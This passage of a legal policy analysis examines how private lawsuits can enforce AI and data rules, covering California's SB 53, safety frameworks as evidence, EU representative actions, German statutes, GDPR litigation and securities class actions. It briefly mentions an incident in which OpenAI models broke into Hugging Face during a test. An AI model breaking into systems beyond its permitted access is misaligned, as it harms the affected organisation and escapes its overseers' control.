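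Even in the stronger case, the hospital's claim may fail because of the kind of harm it suffered. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer would argue that legislators did not write the law to prevent a $20 million loss at one hospital, and could add that their stated intent was "to create more transparency". The hospital could reply that, in the same sentence, legislators wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A Brookings explainer describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate, but the statute does not expressly state that developers owe this duty to the people they injure.

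The developer might also argue that a framework is not a statute. In January 2025, a California appeals court refused to apply the presumption to a breach of a land-use permit, as Horvitz & Levy's *Violation of conditional use permit is not negligence per se* (2025) reports. Like a permit, a framework binds a single company. The hospital's best answer is that the developer violated SB 53 itself, which requires the developer to comply with its framework.

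Claimants can sometimes use rules that a public agency normally enforces. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), a roofer injured an ankle when a scaffold collapsed and won at trial using workplace-safety rules. The California Supreme Court held that a change in the law allowed those rules to set the standard of care in suits against third parties. But the accident happened before the change, so the roofer could not keep the judgment. States differ in how much weight they give a breach. A Lawfare article on AI developers' liability describes it as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence where the statute protects against the harm in question.

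A claimant may also be able to use a breach under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. It allows suits over violations of other statutes, sometimes even those that give no private right of action. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let customers rely on federal rules about bank disclosures after Congress had repealed the private right to enforce them. However, a private claimant must have lost money or property and can win only an injunction and the return of money, not damages, so the hospital could not recover its losses this way. A subscriber who paid for a model because of a false safety statement might qualify. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general, and the subscriber would not be seeking that penalty, but it is unsettled whether courts will accept the distinction.

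### Safety frameworks as promises and evidence

A frontier safety framework describes how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will apply. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were all built around this voluntary practice.

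A framework is rarely a contract. A large business customer can have the framework's commitments written into a purchase agreement, but a stranger injured by the model has no agreement with the developer. A framework is more useful to plaintiffs as a representation, meaning a statement on which a customer relies. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Customers can't enforce those bans directly, but the same false statement may violate consumer law. In New York, they would need to show deception. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026) explains that private parties there can sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones.

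For an injured stranger, the framework is mainly evidence of what a careful developer does. Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to work out what reasonable care means from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that courts already use documents this way, including the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. California and New York have strengthened these claims by stating in their laws that the major developers have established frameworks as "an industry best practice".

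AI companies promise little in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these documents against a list of criteria, and the median company got 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have got 54%. For risk governance, the median was 20%, and a company that matched the best scores would have got 75%. A claimant would use the higher numbers to show that better precautions were possible, and a developer would use the medians to show that it did what most of the industry does. Industry custom does not settle whether precautions were adequate in American law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most of their competitors lacked them too.

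Developers also control what they promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can commit to almost nothing, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 requires the company to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, but the reasons don't have to be good. The group preferred the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Those requirements would have given New York courts a standard to borrow in negligence cases, but the New York State Legislature has since replaced them with framework duties much like California's. Companies may promise even less in future frameworks if courts rely heavily on the current ones to rule against them.

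### Representative actions in the EU

European consumer groups have had a more direct route since August 2026. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the Representative Actions Directive, the EU law under which qualified entities can sue businesses on behalf of consumers. *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, counts 68 EU laws within the directive's scope. Qualified entities must sue on a not-for-profit basis and can ask for an injunction, compensation or both. Ireland has three qualified entities, all working on civil liberties or digital rights. In May 2025, one of them, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, got permission to bring the country's first such action, over online advertising.

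This can help where a duty applies but no authority is in place to enforce it, as with Denmark's labelling duties. A qualified entity could ask a Danish court to order a company to disclose that its chatbot is a machine. Under the directive, the entity would not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless. But the order would bind only that company. The directive also covers only businesses' dealings with consumers, so it would not help the victim of a deepfake made by a private individual.

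It is less certain that private parties can sue developers of general-purpose models. These developers could argue that the Commission's exclusive power to enforce their duties excludes national courts as well as national authorities. A consumer group would answer that Article 110 covers the whole Act.

Compensation is harder to win than an injunction. The directive lets people sue together but creates no new right to damages, so claimants must base that part of their case on another law. They must also identify who should be compensated. *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* (Nikiforov, 2025) argues that this requirement excludes many people harmed by AI, because a model can sort them into groups they do not know exist.

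Suppose a gambling site's model labels 30,000 visitors "susceptible to compulsive spending" and shows them more aggressive offers. The label changes with their behaviour, and none of them knows about it. In a summary on the blog Transformative Private Law, Nikiforov explains why neither of the main EU instruments fits such a group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives compensation to identifiable people whose data a company processed, and an association needs their mandate to claim it for them. The Representative Actions Directive protects consumers, so it excludes workers scored by an employer's software, students ranked by an admissions system and welfare recipients flagged by a fraud detector. An injunction could still protect the whole group of gamblers, because nobody has to name its members.

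Nikiforov proposes that countries let groups sue on behalf of everyone who does not opt out, accept online expressions of support as proof that an association represents the victims, and sort claimants into categories with standard awards. Nikiforov would also extend representative actions to people who are not consumers, which would cover the workers, students and welfare recipients. Opt-out suits would help the gamblers only if someone could eventually identify them, perhaps from the site's records, which a court might have to order the company to hand over.

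### German protective-statute claims and suits by competitors

Under Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, people can claim compensation from anyone who breaks a statute that protects them. The claimant has to show that the statute protects individuals and not only the general public.

Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* applies this test to two duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. They must have a policy for respecting copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work for data, and they must publish a summary of their training material. The article concludes that copyright holders should be able to sue over both. Authorities could hardly check that every refusal is respected, so private suits would make the rules more effective. Ignoring a refusal also creates a direct link between the company and the copyright holder.

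The argument draws on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Muñoz* (2002), the court let a fruit trader sue a competitor over EU quality standards for grapes. In *Mercedes-Benz* (2023), it held that EU rules on vehicle approval also protect the buyer of a diesel car with unlawful emissions software. According to the article, however, the court has given no clear criteria for such claims. The argument should work best for rules that protect particular people, such as the AI Act's ban on exploiting someone's age or disability, and looks weaker for the duty to assess risks to society as a whole.

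Competitors can sue under Section 3a of Germany's Act Against Unfair Competition, which treats the breach of certain rules on market conduct as unfair. A company that labels its chatbots could seek an injunction against a rival that does not. Competitors understand the technology and can afford lawyers, which makes them more capable enforcers than most injured users. But they choose their cases to win business, so they are likely to prioritize missing labels that cost them sales over hidden dangers that don't affect their sales.

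### Duties that do not apply yet

Suppose a hiring system in Germany unfairly rejects an applicant in early 2027. The AI Act's duties for such systems start in December 2027, so the employer and the software company have not broken them. A qualified entity would have no infringement to challenge, and a claim under Section 823(2) would fail for the same reason. The applicant could cite the adopted text as evidence of what a careful company already does, but the company would reply that legislators had deliberately given it more time. Illinois claimants face a similar wait, because the state's framework duty and audits begin only in 2028.

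The applicant is left with general law. Discrimination law may help if the system treated women or older applicants worse. Germany's main tort provision, Section 823(1), protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not money alone, so it would seldom cover a lost salary. American courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants them to make an exception where a model causes economic or emotional injury through conduct that would be serious wrongdoing in a human.

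General law is also all that a claimant has where no rule exists, as with the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face.

| Route | Who can sue | What they can get | Gaps it can fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private right of action, as in SB 243 | People injured by a violation | Injunction; actual loss or $1,000 per violation; legal fees | Authority missing or inactive |
| Breach of a public-enforcement statute, used in a negligence suit | People injured by the breach | Damages | Authority missing or inactive |
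| California unfair-competition claim | People who lost money or property | Injunction; return of money | Authority missing or inactive |
| EU representative action | Qualified entities | Injunction; compensation for consumers if other law allows it | Authority missing or inactive |
| German protective-statute claim | People the rule protects | Damages; injunction | Authority missing or inactive |
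| German unfair-competition suit | Competitors and some associations | Mainly an injunction | Authority missing or inactive |
| Developer's own framework | Misled customers; injured people, as evidence | Depends on the claim it supports | All four, if the framework covers the risk |
| General tort and consumer law | Injured people and consumers | Damages; injunction | All four |

### Suing before anyone is hurt

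Most of these claims require an injury, so they are of little use against a disaster that has not happened. Article III of the US Constitution also requires an injury in federal court. It limits federal courts to real disputes, so a claimant must have standing, which means a "concrete and particularized" injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

The Supreme Court explained the rule in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) with the example of a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely. The Court said this is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages. By the same reasoning, people mislabeled by an algorithm cannot claim damages in federal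 court if nobody else sees the label.

The rule on injunctions is more flexible, because a risk of future harm can be enough if it is imminent and substantial. Hugging Face might meet that standard if OpenAI planned to repeat the test that led to the break-in, since Hugging Face was the victim of that recent incident. Someone who wanted to stop a laboratory from building a model that might one day endanger humanity would have much more trouble. They would have to show that the disaster was close, and courts tend to leave dangers shared by everyone to elected politicians. The laboratory could also argue that an order against it would achieve little while its competitors kept building similar models. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considers whether AI executives' own warnings about extinction could support such a suit, and its headline gives the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast".

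State courts do not have to follow Article III, but the claims available there usually require an injury too, as claims under SB 243 do. The EU's representative action is the main exception among the routes described here, because a qualified entity can seek an injunction without proving a loss. The action still requires a breach of an applicable rule, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

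### Should legislators create new rights to sue?

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophes. Liability would apply when a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion or more in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and developers could not use contracts to force them into private arbitration. A company that released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the laboratory.

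In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, Goldberg and Hansen argue against new private rights of action for AI. They say lawyers who profit from enforcement pursue technical violations that hurt nobody, and companies settle because defending a case costs too much. A regulator can instead give a company a chance to fix an honest mistake. Their main example is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which allows up to $1,500 per unwanted call or text. Claimants filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. Goldberg and Hansen also think injured people can already sue under consumer, privacy and discrimination law.

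The telephone figures show that fixed damages attract lawsuits, but not how many of those suits lacked merit. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court sent a man's claim over false information in an online profile back to an appeals court, which ruled in 2017 that he had standing. The paper incorrectly says the Supreme Court held that the claim should be dismissed.

The institute's bill takes effect only after a catastrophe, so the concern about suits without victims, though reasonable, does not apply to it. The concern applies better to SB 243's $1,000 minimum, although that law also requires an injury. The real disagreement is over whether existing law is enough for people who have been hurt. Goldberg and Hansen are most persuasive when the victim knows what happened and an ordinary claim fits, as with a rejected job applicant who can show discrimination. Their argument is weaker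 for someone who would need a lab's internal records to prove that the lab was careless.

The institute's bill would not help most such people either, because its thresholds are so high. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would cover smaller harms. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes the bill as allowing an injured person who was not a user of the model to recover damages from its developer if the model's conduct would count as negligent or intentional had a human done the same. The developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care. After a catastrophe, the institute's bill would relieve victims of having to prove the hardest points, but many could still go uncompensated if the developer lacked the money to pay.

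## What did private GDPR suits achieve while regulators were slow?

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, began to apply in May 2018. Every member state already had a data protection authority, so complainants faced delay, especially in cases against the largest technology companies, rather than the gap that Denmark now has with the AI Act's labelling duties. The GDPR also lets people sue, and claimants have used that right for long enough to show what lawsuits can do while a regulator is slow.

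### Complaints and lawsuits

Article 77 lets anyone complain to a data protection authority about the handling of their data. The authority can fine the company but cannot award the complainant any money. If the company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main EU office leads the case and consults the others. Meta, Google and Apple all have their main EU offices in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission has led many of the biggest cases.

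The other route is through the courts. Article 79 lets people sue a company that has infringed their rights, and Article 82 entitles them to compensation for "material or non-material damage", which covers distress as well as financial loss. Under Article 80, they can authorise a non-profit body to act for them. Member states may also let such bodies act without authorisation, but not to claim compensation. A person can complain to the authority and sue at the same time. As Leiser explains in *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation* (2026), no general rule makes a court wait for the authority or settles how much weight the authority's findings carry in a damages claim.

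In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that Ireland's data protection authority had yet to resolve 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to it, a figure the authority disputed. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy lawyer, and his non-profit noyb brought some of the best-known cases. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish authority fined Meta €390 million over the two services in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Its draft decision had accepted Meta's main legal argument, and the other European authorities had to overrule it.

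Schrems's two victories at the EU's Court of Justice also grew out of a complaint to a regulator, and the litigation mainly served to make that regulator act. In 2013, Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The authority declined to investigate, so he took it to court, and in 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the EU–US agreement on data transfers. The authority brought the next case itself, and in 2020 the court struck down the replacement agreement. The complaint led to a €1.2 billion fine in May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems filed it.

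Schrems also brought a true private suit against Meta, which took even longer. He sued in 2014, after spending three years trying to get a full copy of the data Facebook held on him, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. In 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that he could sue in Austria as a consumer, but could not add claims that other users had assigned to him. The Austrian Supreme Court ended the case in December 2025. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that Meta had 14 days to hand over all the data, with its sources, purposes and recipients. The court also held that Meta could not justify personalised advertising as necessary to its contract with users, an argument the European authorities had rejected three years earlier. The suit's distinctive result was therefore access to information, which the court ordered after rejecting Meta's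 claims of trade secrecy.

### Who can sue

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Facebook over free games on its platform. By clicking to play, users agreed that the game's maker could collect their data and post on their behalf. vzbv sued without a request from any user and without identifying anyone whose rights Facebook had violated. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v vzbv* (C-319/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows national law to permit such suits, as long as the practice could affect identifiable people.

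An association can therefore challenge a practice without first finding a victim, which matters when users do not know what a company does with their data. But the case was slow. The Court of Justice had to answer a second question in 2024, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not rule for vzbv until March 2025, in a dispute over game pages from 2012.

Competitors gained a similar right in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024). A German pharmacist, not a customer, sued a rival who sold medicines through Amazon without asking customers for explicit consent to the use of their order data. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not stop competitors from suing over a breach under national unfair-competition law. It also held that the orders were health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, even though the medicines did not require a prescription.

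### What a breach is worth

Courts have disagreed about whether a privacy breach deserves compensation when the victim has lost no money. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales. He said Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012 by getting around privacy settings in Apple's browser. He suggested £750 for each user, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because Lloyd wanted the same sum for everyone without proving what had happened to any of them. Under the pre-GDPR British law that applied, each person had to show financial loss or distress. Proving this for millions of people individually would have cost too much, so the ruling all but ended mass privacy claims of this kind in the UK.

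The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies from information such as where they lived. One man, offended by the party it had assigned to him, asked for €1,000. The court held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle a person to compensation, so he had to show damage, but that the damage does not have to reach any level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court added that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

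Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, holding that losing control of one's data, even briefly, is damage in itself, so claimants need not prove misuse or fear. The case concerned a Facebook friend-finding feature that outsiders had used between 2018 and 2019 to match phone numbers to profiles. They later published data on 533 million users. The court suggested that about €100 would be reasonable compensation for the loss of control alone.

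The leak affected about 6 million people in Germany. If all of them collected €100, Meta would owe €600 million, more than twice the €265 million the Irish authority fined it in 2022 over the same leak. That fine came to about 50 cents for each of the 533 million users affected worldwide.

Meta will pay that much only if nearly everyone claims. If one user in ten claimed, the total would be €60 million. A €100 claim is hardly worth bringing alone, as with the overcharged tenants in the pricing example. In December 2024, vzbv began a collective case so that affected users could register without hiring their own lawyers. They still have to sign up, and many will not bother for €100.

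### Six years without a ruling on the merits

The Privacy Collective (TPC), a Dutch foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of ten million Dutch internet users. It accused the companies of using cookies, small files that track people across websites, to build profiles of these users for advertisers. It wanted €500 per person from each company, or €10 billion in total. TPC's first letters to the companies were dated 3 June 2020, according to an Amsterdam District Court judgment, and Dutch News' *Consumer privacy group files privacy breach court case against Oracle and Salesforce* (2020) reported the suit that August.

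The District Court dismissed the case in December 2021 because TPC had not shown that enough people supported it. An appeal court disagreed in June 2024, and Houthoff's *Damages class action against Oracle and Salesforce admissible* (2024) told the law firm's clients that the claim would go ahead. But the companies appealed, and Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) explains that the District Court paused the case until the Dutch Supreme Court had ruled.

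On 17 July 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's decision to revive the claim. The appeal court had accepted the support of a "not insignificant number" of people, when it should have asked whether a large enough share of the group backed the claim. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) adds that anonymous "likes" on TPC's website do not count without proof that they came from members of the group. Another appeal court, in The Hague, must now decide the question.

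Even a win there may not be enough, because under the Dutch rules the claim covers everyone who does not opt out, which may conflict with Article 80's requirement of authorisation. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) says the answer depends on a case against Amazon (C-523/25), which was still before the Court of Justice in August 2026. According to CMS, a Dutch appeal court has already paused the GDPR part of a suit against TikTok for the same reason.

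Six years after TPC sued, no court has decided whether Oracle or Salesforce broke the law. Oracle left the advertising business in 2024, and TPC's lawyer suggested to the Dutch trade magazine Computable that the suit may have contributed. That is hard to verify, because Oracle's advertising revenue had also collapsed. A US class action over similar tracking began in 2022 and ended two years later when Oracle agreed to pay $115 million, without a ruling on whether the tracking was legal.

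### A quick win under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places extra duties on the largest, including offering a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had one, but users struggled to find it, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued over this in September 2025, ahead of a national election.

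On 2 October, the District Court in Amsterdam gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to find and the choice permanent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the judgment as the first of its kind under the DSA. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, had not said what a compliant design would look like. Meta argued that the Commission and European regulators should decide the question, not national courts.

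Another judge suspended the order until the end of the year, so it did not take effect before the election. Meta changed its apps on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

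The judgment contains little about the DSA itself, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law. Meta says it will still contest that finding in full proceedings, and it has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds. The legal interpretation therefore rests on one urgent ruling by a lower court, which Meta has to follow only for users in the Netherlands.

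Bits of Freedom also had to check whether Meta complied. According to its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), staff tested the apps for months with help from users and technical experts. Meta often shows different groups different versions of a screen, so the testers could not always tell an experiment from a bug or a breach. They had to rely on what users saw, whereas a regulator could have demanded internal records. By August 2026, Meta seemed to be following all the orders. The court awarded Bits of Freedom less than €5,000 in costs for its work on the appeal.

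### The attempt to stop Meta's AI training

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram, starting on 27 May. Users could object, but Meta would not ask for their consent. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction on 12 May. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

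Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The court accepted that training AI was such an interest and that Meta had no less intrusive way that would work as well. Meta had also limited the intrusion by using only public posts, removing some identifying details and letting users object. The association argued that mixing Facebook and Instagram data violated the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for dominant platforms. The court replied that the DMA forbids linking the same person's data across services but does not forbid putting unlinked data into one training set. Taylor Wessing (2025) advised that any company that wants to train AI on customer data can use the reasoning as guidance.

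The judges had eleven days, however, and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice in an interim case. In *AI hot mess* (2025), the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch criticises them for relying heavily on a one-page press release that the Irish authority issued the night before the hearing. The release endorsed Meta's safeguards without citing any provision of the GDPR. Pesch also says the court reversed the view it had expressed at the hearing. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them from the association's side, and the official minutes don't record the discussion.

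The failed lawsuit also weakened public enforcement. At the hearing, Hamburg's data protection authority had announced an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. It dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position, and Meta began training the same day. A year earlier, noyb had complained to authorities in eleven countries, the North Rhine-Westphalian association had sent Meta a warning letter, and Meta had postponed the training after the Irish authority intervened. The lawsuit did not delay the training, but the earlier pressure through regulators had delayed it by about eleven months.

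SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied to another German court on 27 June, a month after training began. That court dismissed the application in August because the matter was no longer urgent enough. A claimant who wants a court to stop AI training therefore has very little time to apply after the company announces it.

Neither decision settles whether the training was lawful. The Cologne ruling allows no further appeal (Loschelder, 2025), but a court can still reach a different result in full proceedings (noyb, *Meta AI*, 2025). In February 2026, SOMI began a collective suit in Germany seeking damages over the training (MLex, *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design*, 2026).

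Across these disputes, the time taken depended more on the remedy than on whether the case went to a regulator or a court.

| Case | What the complainant or claimant wanted | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| noyb's complaints about Facebook and Instagram | Regulator to act on forced consent | Fines, January 2023 | Over 4½ years |
| Schrems's complaint about data transfers | Regulator to stop transfers | Fine and order to suspend transfers, May 2023 | Almost 10 years |
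| Schrems's Austrian suit | Full access to data | Granted, December 2025 | 11 years |
| TPC v Oracle and Salesforce | Damages for ten million people | No ruling on the merits | 6 years so far |
| Bits of Freedom v Meta | Interim order to change the apps | Apps changed, January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cologne AI-training case | Interim order to stop training | Refused, May 2025 | 11 days |

### Clearer law or more claims?

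Leiser sees a risk that GDPR litigation will become an industry. Courts disagree about what counts as damage, some countries make group claims easy, and AI tools have made it cheap to find possible breaches and draft complaints. Experienced organisations can therefore move from regulators to courts and then to collective suits over much the same conduct, leaving companies never sure a dispute has ended. Leiser would keep collective claims but tie them more closely to proven harm and have courts take earlier decisions into account. A think tank within the law firm Hunton published Leiser's paper. More than 85 member companies help fund the think tank, and many such companies are potential defendants.

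The figures in the paper support only part of the argument. Hamburg's data protection authority received 4,220 complaints in 2025, 62% more than the year before, and partly attributes the increase to AI tools, but these complaints were not lawsuits. Only nine of the Dutch collective cases registered by July 2023 concerned privacy. That count may understate the trend, since Houthoff reports a dramatic rise in such claims in recent years.

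Courts have also begun to filter out weak claims. Leiser describes a January 2026 ruling in which a Dutch court rejected a suit against X, partly because the suit lumped together data practices across tens of thousands of apps. In *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), a man signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later what data the shop held on him, and claimed €1,000 when it refused to answer. The Court of Justice held that a company may reject such a request if it can prove that the person was only trying to create a claim for damages.

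Courts had already turned down two attempts to stop Meta's AI training, so SOMI's new suit over it looks like the repeated litigation that Leiser describes. But those courts ruled on urgent applications and left the main question open, so a full trial would be the first chance to answer it.

Private suits answered some questions that regulators could not or did not, but they have clarified the GDPR's remedies more than the duties those remedies enforce. Only lawsuits could establish what Article 82 means, because no authority can award compensation. The Dutch ruling on feeds also answered a question that the Commission had left open. Most of the leading GDPR rulings, however, concern who can sue and what they must prove to be paid, and they give much less guidance on how a company may use data. The most detailed European guidance on AI training came from the regulators, who adopted a joint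 opinion in December 2024 at Ireland's request.

### Which lessons apply to AI rules?

The GDPR experience with injunctions is the most applicable to AI rules. Qualified entities can already seek injunctions for breaches of the AI Act, and the Bits of Freedom case suggests that they suit duties whose breach is easy to see. Users can check for themselves whether an app remembers a setting or a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. In the Cologne case, the judges had to weigh a company's interests against those of millions of users, relying mostly on the company's own account of its safeguards. A suit over whether a developer has properly assessed its model's risks would be more like the Cologne case.

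These cases also bear on whether private parties can sue developers of general-purpose models, whose duties only the Commission can publicly enforce. The Commission alone also enforces some of the DSA's duties on very large platforms, including the duty to offer a feed without profiling, but the Dutch court applied that duty to Meta anyway. The Cologne court likewise found no sign that private suits under the DMA must give way to the Commission. It relied partly on a DMA article that expressly provides for representative actions, and Article 110 of the AI Act makes a similar link to such actions. Both rulings favour claimants, although two national courts cannot settle the point for the AI Act.

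In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines under the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Associations may therefore be able to use the DSA against some of ChatGPT's features without waiting for the AI Act.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 82, so the compensation model carries over poorly. Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, explains that the EU left civil liability for AI to its product liability rules, which require a defective product. Someone who chats with an unlabelled bot cannot claim €100 under the AI Act, so there is no sum to multiply by millions of users. German claimants might use the protective-statute rule, but they would have to prove a loss that German law compensates. The AI Act also lacks the GDPR's express right to sue a regulator for ignoring a complaint, so anyone following Schrems's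 example must rely on national administrative law.

Many AI systems process personal data, so the GDPR already applies to them. This helps job applicants rejected by a hiring system before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice applied it to a credit score on which lenders relied heavily, even though the lenders formally made the decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a woman was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that an authority or court must decide any claim of trade secrecy. Both cases began with complaints to regulators, but a rejected applicant can rely on the rulings in a private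 suit, first to find out how the system reached its decision and then to claim compensation if the decision broke the GDPR and caused damage.

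## What do securities class actions show about enforcement by shareholders?

American shareholders have gone to court for decades, usually in class actions, to enforce the duty not to mislead investors. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces the same duty. Payouts in the shareholder suits are much larger than in the European privacy cases. *Securities Class Action Settlements*, a yearly count by the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, found 74 settlements worth $3.0 billion in 2025. Two companies that develop frontier AI sold shares to the public in 2026, so investors can now bring such suits over what those companies say about safety.

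### From a false statement to a lawsuit

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, in connection with buying or selling securities. Neither the rule nor the statute that authorises it expressly gives investors a right to sue, but a federal judge recognised one in 1946, and the Supreme Court later accepted it.

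Suppose a listed company sells AI software that reads X-rays. It announces that the software was 95% accurate in hospital trials, although its executives know the true figure was 70%. After the announcement, investors buy 20 million shares at $50 each. They still hold them when a newspaper publishes the real results and the price falls to $45. They can claim $5 per share, or $100 million in total.

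Most of those buyers never read the announcement, but a fraud claim normally requires proof that the victim relied on the lie. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance, based on a theory called "fraud on the market". Under this theory, the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so anyone who pays that price relies indirectly on a public falsehood that distorted it. Without the presumption, a judge would have to ask what each of thousands of buyers had read, and a class action would be impossible. A company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price.

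Investors also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused their loss. If a general drop in technology shares caused $2 of the $5 fall, the claim shrinks to $60 million.

### How the suits end

Nearly half of securities class actions fail. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings*, in its review of 2025, found that 46% of the federal suits filed since 1997 had settled and 45% had been dismissed. Only 22 suits, or 0.4%, reached trial. Of the suits filed between 2015 and 2022, 54% were dismissed and 39% settled. The law firm Cooley (2026), citing the consultancy NERA, reported 139 dismissals in 2025, up from 105 the year before.

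The median settlement in 2025 was $17.3 million, the highest since 1997, and the median case took 3.5 years to settle. In Rule 10b-5 cases the median was $16.0 million, or 6.5% of estimated investor losses. The percentage falls as losses grow, from 33.4% where estimated losses were below $25 million to 3.0% where they exceeded $1 billion. For a claim the size of the X-ray company's, the 2025 median was 5.6%, so its investors might expect $5.6 million before lawyers' fees. Cornerstone Research warns that the loss estimates follow the claimants' method and don't measure actual economic losses, so the true rate of recovery may be higher.

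*SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by the claimants' law firm Labaton, compares securities class actions favourably with public enforcement, reporting that they returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024 while SEC enforcement returned $345 million. But the SEC also won orders for $8.2 billion that year, more than half of it from a single bankrupt cryptocurrency company. The comparison shows that class actions return more money to investors, but not that they punish more fraud.

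### The 1995 reform

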